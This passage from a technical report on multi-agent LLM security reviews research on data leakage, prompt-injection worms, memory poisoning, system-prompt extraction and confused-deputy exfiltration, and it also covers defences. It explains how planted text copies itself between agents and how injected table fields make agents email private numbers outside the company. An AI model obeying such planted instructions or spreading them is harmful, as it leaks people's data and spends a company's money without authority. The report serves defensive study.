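Newer models did not reliably solve the problem. Across the larger arrangements, GPT-5-mini passed protected data to added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%. Gemini almost never forwarded structured details such as account numbers, but it forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time. A filter that looks for number formats would therefore add little protection for Gemini, because it would miss the criminal histories.

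Leakage depended more on the framework than on the model. With the same model, prompts and tasks, it ranged from 0.29% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% in Microsoft's AutoGen. Four of the eight frameworks stayed below 0.7% and the other four were above 21%. Moving the same agents to another framework could therefore change a company's leakage rate considerably, so the company should repeat its tests after a move.

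Agents also disclosed the protected value more often when a scripted turn asked them to confirm something. They did so 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn. If the retailer's orchestrator asks the records agent to confirm that it has the right customer, the records agent may well repeat the customer's address when it only needs to answer "yes".

### Harmless answers that identify someone together

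Every recipient can be authorised, and every message minimal, and a secret can still come out. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 employees and one of them has made an anonymous complaint. A manager asks three agents about the complainant. The personnel agent says that the person works at the Leeds warehouse, the payroll agent that they joined this year, and the rota agent that they work nights. Each fact is true of one employee in ten, so each answer alone leaves 100 candidates. If the facts are independent, the expected number of employees who fit all three is

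1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1

That is an average, so the manager can't be certain of having found the right person. The complainant fits by definition, and the chance that none of the other 999 employees also fits is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. A fourth independent fact of the same kind would raise it to about 90%. These figures assume that the facts are independent. If the Leeds warehouse opened this year and runs only at night, all three facts may describe the same 100 people, in which case the manager learns nothing new from the second and third answers.

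Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal something confidential when combined, which intelligence agencies and statisticians have long called the mosaic effect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formalises the problem as deciding whether a user who is authorised to access items *d*₁ to *d*ⱼ is also authorised to have *r*, the result of combining them with a function *f*. Access rules normally cover each item but not the result. The general problem is unsolved, and agents make it harder to write a rule for *r* in advance because they may choose which records to fetch as they go.

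*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measures the effect in 119 scenarios. Several defender agents each hold one table, and no table contains the secret. In one example, the tables link customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. An attacker who queries all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart. In other scenarios, answering harmless questions also requires combining tables, so a defence that refuses everything scores badly.

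The researchers gave the attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order. The leakage is therefore close to the most this attacker could achieve, and an attacker that had to devise its own plan would probably do worse.

They then compared defences. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of secrets the defenders protected and the second is the share of harmless questions that still got a correct answer.

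| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defender reasons step by step about its own table | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| It also has a list of sensitive combinations and its past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| It also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One defender votes several times, and any vote to block is final | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
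| Defenders pool their query histories and vote, and any vote to block is final | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

GPT-5 made good use of the list and its past queries, while the other two models gained little or nothing from them. Pooling histories gave the best compromise for Gemini, but for Qwen one defender voting repeatedly did about as well on average. The strictest measure counted a defence as successful only if it protected the secret and also answered the matching harmless question. The best defence did both in 61.8% of pairs.

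Pooling also creates a security risk, because the shared history contains the agents' answers. Anyone who gained access to it would find the attacker's fragments already collected in one place.

Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents' views from ordinary runs for a protected value that neither agent held but both together would reveal, and found none. This is compatible with Patil and colleagues' result, because they built tables that fit together and gave an attacker a plan, and the ordinary runs had neither. A company should therefore look hardest at places where one person can question several agents whose records share an identifier, such as a customer number. Replacing the agents with ordinary searchable databases wouldn't remove the risk, because it is the attacker who combines the records.

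### Why a limit on each agent is not enough

One possible safeguard is to limit how much each agent's output reveals about the secrets that agent holds. Mutual information, written I(*O*; *S*), measures how much seeing an output *O* reduces uncertainty about a secret *S*. It is zero if the output reveals nothing about the secret, and one bit if the output settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

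Even a limit of zero can fail. Suppose the retailer's first agent knows whether a customer is under investigation for fraud, and its output records only whether the answer matches a coin toss, with heads counting as yes. This output reveals nothing to anyone who doesn't know the toss, but the second agent does know it, so it can work out the answer and include it in the final output. The customer's status is then public, even though neither agent's output revealed anything about that agent's own secrets.

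Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, exclude shared knowledge of this kind and work out what the limits then guarantee. Their *N* agents work in a line. Each receives the previous agent's output and some task data, and holds a secret of its own. The secrets are independent of one another, and an earlier secret can influence later outputs only through what the agents pass on. If each agent's output reveals at most ε about its own secret, then the final output *O*ₙ satisfies

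I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ (2ᴺ − 1)ε

The total ceiling is 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. Each agent's ceiling is double the previous one's because a reader who already knows the earlier agents' secrets can separate their influence from the agent's output and see its own secret more clearly. The proof bounds this advantage by the sum of the earlier agents' ceilings. The first agent can reveal at most ε, the second 2ε and the third 4ε, which add up to 7ε. When limits differ between agents, the earliest agent's limit affects the total most because its contribution doubles with each later agent.

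Under these assumptions, the limits bound the whole system, but only loosely. The theorem gives an upper bound on leakage and does not show that real chains come close to it. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also tested chains of two to five small models. With a LLaMA model on medical questions, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, which they take as support for the theorem. But they averaged what each agent revealed about its own secret, and did not measure what the final output revealed about all the secrets. In their experiment, individual agents leaked more in longer chains, which is a different effect from small leaks compounding.

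A team should test what someone could learn from all the messages together as well as from each one. *LCGuard* (2026) calls the first system-level leakage and the second local leakage. Testing the messages together is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company sees only its own side of the exchange, as *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out.

### The system's own secrets

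A multi-agent deployment also contains confidential information about itself, including its agents' standing instructions, their tools and which agents communicate with each other. If the refund agent's instructions exempt claims under $50 from review, a fraudster who learns this can claim $49 to avoid review.

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could extract such details. In the attack, called MASLeak, the attacker sends requests to the first agent and sees only the final answer. The attack succeeds only if a request reaches the target agent, that agent reveals its instructions, and the agents after it carry the text through to the final answer. The chance of success is the product of the chances at the three stages, so even with an 80% chance at each stage, the attack would work only about half the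 time.

The researchers built 810 test systems with three to six agents and ran them on four models from 2024. They report success rates of 87% for instructions and 92% for system architecture. The detailed results are more mixed:

- The 87% matches the average similarity in meaning between the extracted and original instructions on GPT-4o, the most vulnerable model. The attack recovered an agent's standing prompt word for word in 52% to 72% of cases, depending on the model.
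- It identified an agent's tools correctly in 35% to 71% of cases.
- It was most accurate about structure, scoring 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1 for the number of agents and 0.87 to 0.90 for the connections between them.

The attack did about as well on ten applications built with the CrewAI framework and ten on the commercial platform Coze, and it typically needed fewer than ten queries. Techniques for extracting a single agent's instructions mostly failed, even after the researchers adapted them to groups of agents.

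Defences designed for single agents helped only a little. Warnings and reminders in the prompts reduced word-for-word recovery of standing prompts from 62% to between 46% and 48%. Two detection methods missed 82% and 72% of attacks. The retailer should probably assume that customers can learn its agents' instructions, and keep passwords out of those instructions. It can also choose rules that still work when customers know them. A fraudster who knows about a $50 review threshold can stay under it, but knowing about a monthly cap on each customer's refunds doesn't help anyone exceed it.

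### Redaction, narrower messages and separate memories

Many companies already filter what their AI systems send to users. On a set of AgentLeak tasks without attackers, such a filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1% and left leakage inside the system at 31%. A prompt asking the agents to protect privacy brought leakage to 19% in final outputs and 29% inside the system.

El Yagoubi and colleagues put a filter between the agents that masked any sensitive field the allowed list did not permit in that channel. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, they stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and only 35% to 65% of tasks succeeded. Most of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from blocking data that the agents need.

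This filter had an unusual advantage because it used the benchmark's own lists of sensitive and permitted fields. A company's filter has to recognise sensitive data itself. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that recognises sensitive data, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and disguises or removes it if not.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures that survived |
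|---|---|---|
| Redact everything that looks sensitive | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Check the recipient first | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures remained. Checking the recipient stopped no more leaks than redacting everything, but it preserved most of the information that agents were entitled to share. In 95.5% of the leaks that got through, the filter had failed to recognise the data as sensitive. Better detection would therefore prevent more leaks than finer rules about recipients. Preserving authorised disclosures should also help agents finish their work, although the amount preserved does not show how many tasks they completed.

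Narrower messages avoid the detection problem by leaving the data out. The clinic's verification agent could look up the patient itself and reply "verified". The retailer's records agent could return "refundable up to $38" and a payment reference, without the customer's address. *MNC* (2026) proposes a similar protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication, which controls what conclusions an agent may pass on. In its experiments, agents could still complete tasks under prompts, redaction and access rules for individual facts, but a reader could still infer a good deal from their internal messages. Short answers can also reveal private information, as a booking for a two-hour cancer appointment would. The retailer would also have to decide in advance which answers to allow, and an employee would have to handle claims that don't fit them.

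Companies able to train their own models can also train them to leak less. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalised agents during training for outputs that revealed their secrets. In a chain of two LLaMA models, average leakage fell from 0.49 to 0.06, but accuracy on medical questions also fell, from 95% to 89%.

Memory partitioning gives each agent, task or customer a separate store. The retailer's shared memory is not divided this way, so a note about one customer's address could end up in a reply to another. A separate store for each customer would close that route. But partitioning alone would not have made any of the leaking AgentLeak runs leak-free, because every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final output.

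Ogundoyin and Ikram's framework comparison suggests that shared storage carries data further. In runs of their two-level hierarchy where data could reach any added agent only through an intermediary, it did so 2.8% of the time in AutoGen, where agents pass messages along, and 60.3% of the time in LangGraph, where they share stored state. The frameworks also schedule and control agents differently, so storage may not account for the whole gap. Stricter designs attach labels that restrict where data can go, whichever store it is in.

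The more often agents need something from another store, the more tasks partitioning will stop them from completing. Most refunds concern one customer and one order, so partitioning would rarely prevent the retailer's agents from completing them. Refunding a gift is harder because the refund agent would need both the buyer's payment details and the recipient's complaint, which would be in different stores.

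## Integrity of messages, memory and group decisions

A separate memory store for each customer keeps one customer's address out of replies to another, but it doesn't keep false notes out of a customer's own store. If the refund agent acts on a false note that the retailer owes a customer $400, the retailer loses the money even when the stores are fully separate.

In a group of agents, a team can look for unauthorised changes to four objects:

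| Object | How someone can tamper with it | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a message | Change the words in transit, or get the agent passing them on to change them | A planted line makes the intake agent summarise a $38 claim as $380 |
| Origin of a message | Make it seem to come from someone else | An email copies the format of the orchestrator's instructions |
| Stored state | Add, alter or delete something that agents will read later | A false rule in the shared memory exempts one address from checks |
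| Group decision | Capture or mislead enough members, or change how the system counts their votes | Three of five reviewers approve a claim because of the same forged receipt |

Each object can fail independently of the others. A forged instruction may state the correct amount, so that only its origin is false. A group can also reach a bad decision from genuine messages. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites an experiment in which individually truthful reports led a group of agents to a false conclusion.

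### When a false statement is an integrity failure

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they invent facts and state them confidently. Suppose the retailer adds a reporting agent, which asks the records agent for last month's total refunds. The true total is $14,200. Although nobody has attacked the system, the records agent invents a figure of $41,200 and the reporting agent writes it into the accounts.

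The records agent had permission to answer, so its wrong figure was only an error while it stayed in a message. Writing the figure into the accounts changed something the retailer protects, so whether integrity was lost depends on the retailer's rules. If they require totals to come from the payment service, the reporting agent broke them and the accounts have lost integrity. If they let the agent enter any figure another agent supplies, the change was authorised and the accounts are wrong but have not lost integrity, although the law's phrase "improper information modification" might still cover the change. The first rule is better because ordinary software can check where a number came from much more easily than whether it is true.

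If the $41,200 came from a planted document, the accounts have lost integrity under either rule. The stranger who wrote the document had no right to change the accounts, no matter which agent made the entry.

Researchers differ on when an error counts as a security failure. Yang and colleagues count a loss of accuracy only when it violates a stated property or boundary, which fits the reasoning above. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) defines security as an adversary's ability to exploit an agent, which would exclude the invented figure. That definition suits a test of models under attack, but a company has to correct its accounts whether or not an attacker caused the error.

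Other agents can make an error harder to catch. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argue that the OWASP guide treats hallucinations as isolated events and neglects how they spread. In their example, one agent invents a software function, and a second agent assigned to verify the work accepts it because the first has been reliable before. They also describe a "telephone game" in which a task changes slightly at each hand-off until the last agent does something nobody asked for.

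### How injected text spreads

An injected instruction reaches an agent deep in the system only if every agent along the way passes it on. The attacker can write the instruction so that the first agent copies it into its output. The next agent receives it in a message from the first, obeys it and copies it again.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration that planted instructions can copy themselves from one agent to the next. In its simulated application, the first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and later agents planned, summarised and edited. The paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 pairs, each combining a user request with planted text for scams, malicious links or manipulated content. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went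 further, but their success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history, because the attack ended if any one agent failed to pass them on.

GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5, but attacks on it still succeeded more often overall because GPT-3.5 tended to garble the copy or fail to carry out the instruction. Bazinska and colleagues later tested 34 models and found that better reasoning improved security, while size made no consistent difference, so a larger model is not a safeguard in itself.

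Lee and Tiwari also showed that planted text can spread further by manipulating how agents rank their memories. They simulated a town of agents that talked in random pairs and recalled three memories at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and importance. A language model scored importance out of ten. Planted text normally scored 1.94 with GPT-4o and died out after about three turns. When the text also manipulated the scoring model, it scored 10 and reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns.

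Later researchers moved from simulated applications to software that people use. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They counted a success only when the planted text entered an agent's configuration file, ran after a restart and appeared in the agent's messages to others. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The attacking agent could try up to three times, which raised success by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

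The text deteriorated when models had to copy it themselves, and those chains averaged 3.0 of a possible five steps. The average was 4.1 when agents shared a link to a web page and 4.8 when they recommended an infected add-on. A web page or add-on delivers the same text every time.

The agents do not even need to exchange messages. In *CARI* (2026), a compromised coding agent left an instruction in a file, and a fresh agent read the file and left another. The chain continued for five steps, although the agents shared no history. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied personal assistants connected only by the files their users sent one another. The researchers planted text in one file and ran 36 simulated workplaces and social settings twice with each of four models.

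| Model | Assistants whose memory took on the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in the chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

This attacker had two large advantages. Infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's online service, which put a clean copy of the instructions back in. A company that allows outgoing connections only to approved services would block that step. The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. The table shows what a patient attacker could achieve against assistants with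 open internet access.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found agents more resistant. They put one compromised agent in a team of six coding agents and had it promote an ideology through ordinary messages. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes spread more easily. Haiku agents, for example, took up whale welfare. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped almost all spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

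The results differ partly because the attacks do. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on open persuasion, whereas the file-sharing attack used a service to repair its text and was developed over thousands of runs. The retailer could add a warning with very little effort, but an attacker who tuned the text against warned agents might succeed more often.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in stored state, where it can influence later tasks. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker adds a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June, to a supplier's onboarding document. The agent reads the document on 30 May and saves the payment details as a preference but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July it applies the preference to an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account, even if nobody has opened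 the document in the six weeks since.

Chen and colleagues tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, running each case once per combination. On average, the false content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recalling the content (76.1% of cases) and acting on it (53.7%), so the step where an agent follows or ignores a stored rule offered more chance of protection than the storage or search steps.

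The choice of memory system also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted text in one tool result and followed it through later tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 93 task sequences, then repeated the test with text tuned to each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which it carried out the attack | The same, with tuned text |
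|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Graphiti stored the planted text in nearly every run but usually returned only short facts about how things are related, which often left the attack out. Mem0 extracts facts before saving anything, and planted text got into its memory in only 61% of the untuned runs. Both designs provide some protection by discarding text, but they may discard useful text too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

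The attack was less effective when memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. In that test, on sequences that mixed several kinds of work, Letta's agents never carried out the attack in later tasks, while Memora's did so at least once in 45% of runs. Testing agents with an empty memory may therefore give a misleading result, and the error could be much larger for one memory system than for another.

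Content from other agents deserves particular suspicion. In *MemPoison* (2026), false memories corrupted answers more often when they came from another agent or a tool than when they came from the user. At the retailer, this applies to the intake agent's notes in the shared memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, because a file does no harm until an agent reads it and follows the instructions in it. The retailer therefore needs to control which notes the refund agent reads as well as who can write them.

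### An experiment with four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed the other five agents, which handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. When the only defence was written instructions to resist attacks, 31.2% of all attempts succeeded, as did 43% of those that arrived through tool outputs, such as retrieved documents.

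The researchers then added four defences. The first signed every message between agents and attached a record of its origin. The second filtered each agent's inputs and outputs, the third limited each agent's tools by role, and the fourth monitored for unusual communication patterns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
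|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and origin records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Pattern monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Together, the defences cut overall success to a reported 4.2%. No single defence worked well in every column, which supports using them in combination.

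The exact figures are less certain. The researchers made 50 attempts for each route, so the 48% success rate for planted documents, the most effective route, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 61%. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three models' rates for each route, so a company using only one of these models might see lower rates.

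Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Weighting the bottom row of the table by the number of routes in each column gives 3.2%, not 4.2%. A rate of 2.8% is impossible for four routes with 50 attempts each, because five successes out of 200 would be 2.5% and six would be 3%. Filters around every agent also made no difference to attacks carried in messages between agents, which is odd. These problems cast little doubt on a large reduction, but a risk assessment should not depend on the difference between 3% and 4%.

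A more serious limitation is that Paul and Nandy did not adapt their attacks to the defences. They refined the attacks against the written instructions, then kept them fixed while adding the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, a defence that marked text from other agents with a special symbol blocked every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after they changed the planted text to get around it.

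The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, but the filter flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the workflow's 15 messages, about 29% of ordinary workflows would have at least one harmless message flagged (1 − 0.977¹⁵). Filters that rewrite messages can also damage integrity. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe one that drops part of a query's context, so the database returns the wrong data.

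### What a digital signature proves

To sign a message, an agent's software combines the text with a secret key to produce a short code. The recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the text or signed it with another key, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the sender's key signed the message and that the text has not changed since.

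A signature does not verify anything that happened before signing. If the retailer's intake agent reads a planted email and summarises it as "refund approved, $400", the agent's software will sign the summary like any other. The orchestrator will correctly verify that the message came from the intake agent, but the claim will still be false. The same would be true of an honest mistake or an invented figure.

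This is why signatures left attacks through tool outputs at 43% in Paul and Nandy's experiment. It also makes the fall from 31% to 2.8% for messages between agents hard to explain, because one of those four routes begins with a compromised agent, which can still sign its messages. The origin records may have helped, or the test may have delivered the planted messages without valid signatures. A company should find out which before relying on the 2.8% figure.

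Telling an agent who sent a message does little on its own to stop attacks. When Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of each message, attack success fell by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request lowered the success rate to 3%. However, they wrote the test attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

Signatures are more useful when software can act on what they verify. The retailer could attach a signed list of sources to every refund request, and the payment system could refuse any request that is based only on a customer's email. That rule would block the $400 refund without anyone deciding whether the email was honest. The rule would fail if the intake agent could leave the email off the list, so the software that delivers the email should record the source.

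### Voting and its limits

If one agent can be wrong, the retailer could ask several and follow the majority. With five reviewers who err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If the five reviewers' errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time, less than a tenth as often as one reviewer. If all five rely on the same poisoned document, they will probably all be wrong together, and the four extra reviewers add only cost. Partial dependence also raises the error rate substantially. If a fifth of each reviewer's errors come from a cause that affects all five at once, the majority is wrong about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as with independent errors.

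Agents often share such causes. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts, search tools and sources, any of which can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. The retailer's reviewers would be more independent if each read the original email and order instead of the intake agent's summary, and if some used a different model. They should also vote before seeing one another's answers, because in experiments described in the survey, a single persuasive member swayed the rest. Reading their messages may not reveal collusion, since two captured agents can coordinate through text that looks harmless.

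A different problem arises when some members are actively hostile. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including by telling different colleagues different things. Classical Byzantine agreement lets the honest members reach the same decision despite *f* such members, provided that the group has at least

*n* = 3*f* + 1 members

If up to *f* of *n* agents may be hostile, a member has to decide after *n* − *f* replies, because the hostile agents may never answer. The missing replies may instead be from honest but slow agents, so *f* of the replies it has could still be false. The honest replies, which may number as few as *n* − 2*f*, must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. If two of seven agents are hostile, a member waits for five replies, of which at least three are honest. If three are hostile, it can wait for only four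 replies, and three of them may be false. Seven agents can therefore withstand at most two hostile members.

The retailer may not need this kind of agreement if a trusted payment system collects one vote from each of seven reviewers. Four honest reviewers can then outvote three hostile ones, as long as all four judge the claim correctly. The stricter bound matters when the agents have to agree among themselves without a trusted counter. Meeting it guarantees only that the honest agents agree. If they all start from the same forged receipt, they can follow the procedure correctly and still approve a false refund.

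### Repairing what has been written

If an employee finds a false rule in the shared memory, blocking the sender does not remove it, and a correction in conversation may not last. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), an agent could accept an explicit correction and later return to the attacker's choice of tool, because the false entry was still in storage. Restarting the agents doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times, and the planted text was still in the configuration file in all 90 trials.

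Deleting the original entry may also not be enough. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a note about what it did, and that note can preserve the instruction. *MemoryDojo* tracked original and later entries separately. In its tests with tuned text, a later entry was present in 37% to 63% of the tasks where planted text resurfaced, depending on the memory system. Removing only the originals would have left planted text in those tasks.

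Chen and colleagues measured repair directly by giving agents a general request that did not identify the false entry. Agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but also kept all the required genuine memories in only 56.1%. Results varied greatly with the surrounding software. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, agents repaired 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, instead look for memories that behave abnormally when reactivated and suppress them. They report a reduction of over 95% in the success of backdoor attacks, in which planted content takes effect only when a particular trigger appears.

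Rollback restores a copy of the memory from before the attack, so nobody has to find each false entry. The company has to know when the attack began, since a later copy would contain the false entry too. Rollback also removes genuine entries made after the copy. Suppose a false rule enters the retailer's memory on Monday morning and an employee finds it on Thursday. Restoring Sunday's copy removes the rule and every note derived from it, along with three days of notes about refunds the retailer has paid. A customer who writes again on Friday might then receive a second refund. Before restarting the agents, the retailer should rebuild those notes from the payment service's records.

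The alternative is to delete selectively, which requires a record of the sources behind each entry. An employee could then find every note that depended on the false rule and delete only those. Agents would have to keep that record from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from summaries that omit their sources.

Either way, the retailer must also find copies of the instruction outside the memory. In the largest *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, which had 30 assistants, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. An assistant whose memory had just been cleaned could pick up the instruction again by opening such a file. The retailer should keep the agents disconnected while it removes the original email, any documents the agents wrote from it and any altered configuration files.

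## Authority passed from one agent to another

An agent can cause a loss even when its messages are genuine and its memory is clean, by using its rights for someone who doesn't have them. The retailer's refund agent can pay any customer. If it pays every refund the orchestrator requests, anyone who can influence the orchestrator can in effect spend the retailer's money.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

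Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may make it. A participant delegates when it has another act on its behalf with some or all of its rights. Suppose an employee asks the orchestrator to settle a claim for a broken kettle, and the orchestrator tells the refund agent to pay. The orchestrator's signature authenticates that instruction, but it doesn't show that the employee wanted a refund or had the right to approve one of that size.

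Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, state the rule that delegation should follow: it may copy or narrow the authority that the user granted, but never widen it. If *P*₀ is what the user allowed and *P*ₖ is what an agent may do after *k* hand-offs, then

*P*ₖ ⊆ … ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀

Agents usually hand over tasks in ordinary prose, which can keep the goal and lose the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an example in six steps:

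1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads an email containing text from an untrusted source.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.
6. The payment service confirms who called it, but cannot tell that a stranger's text prompted the call.

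Each request looked valid to whoever received it, but nothing checked the payment against what the user had allowed. Yang and colleagues describe the general failure as a loss of origin, purpose or scope along the chain, and all three were lost here.

An agent that receives a request from another agent is unlikely to notice if the sender lacks the authority to make it. The request arrives as a prompt, and Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that all 18 models they tested would run a harmful command for another agent, including models that had refused the same command when it came another way.

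### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had the right to write to a directory holding both its own records and the company's billing file. A user with no right to change the billing file gave that file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler used its own rights to overwrite it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 describes a modern version, in which a company lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. The guidance doesn't assign the three properties to the steps, but they fit as follows:

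| Step | Property that fails |
|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment | None yet, but the excess access is a vulnerability |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output | None yet, but this is a second vulnerability |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and gains the agent's rights | Integrity of the tool, and confidentiality if the attacker reads the email or contracts |
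| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Integrity of records and actions |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | Integrity in the legal sense, because the apparent source of the actions is false |

Availability survives, although the company would probably have to suspend the agent once it discovered the fraud.

The scenario combines two problems that need different fixes. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can act without the agent, and the company can respond by replacing them. Replacing the credentials would not help if the attacker instead persuades the agent to act, which is the confused deputy problem in the strict sense, because the attacker never needs them.

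### OMNI-LEAK: a theft that access control allowed

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could get data out of a system whose access control worked correctly. An orchestrator directed a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table of employees' departments and a private table that included their US social security numbers. The database agent had the rights of whoever was using the system. When the user had ordinary rights, the agent could not read the private table or learn that it existed, so an attacker with those rights could not get the private data by questioning the agent directly.

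The attacker instead planted text in the public table, in the field for a department's name. The theft then took four steps:

1. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, and fetches the social security numbers.
3. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address.
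4. The orchestrator instructs the email agent, which sends them.

The access control worked correctly at step 2, because this user was entitled to see the numbers, but it did not check who had written the text that prompted the search. AgentLeak mostly measured oversharing inside a system, whereas in this case the data left the company.

The researchers wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one that used the database's layout and one that didn't. They ran every combination of text version, five questions and three database sizes ten times, which made 3,000 runs for each of five models. A run counted as a leak only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of queries per leak, as a range across the three databases.

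| Model running all three agents | Attacker knew the layout | Attacker did not know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
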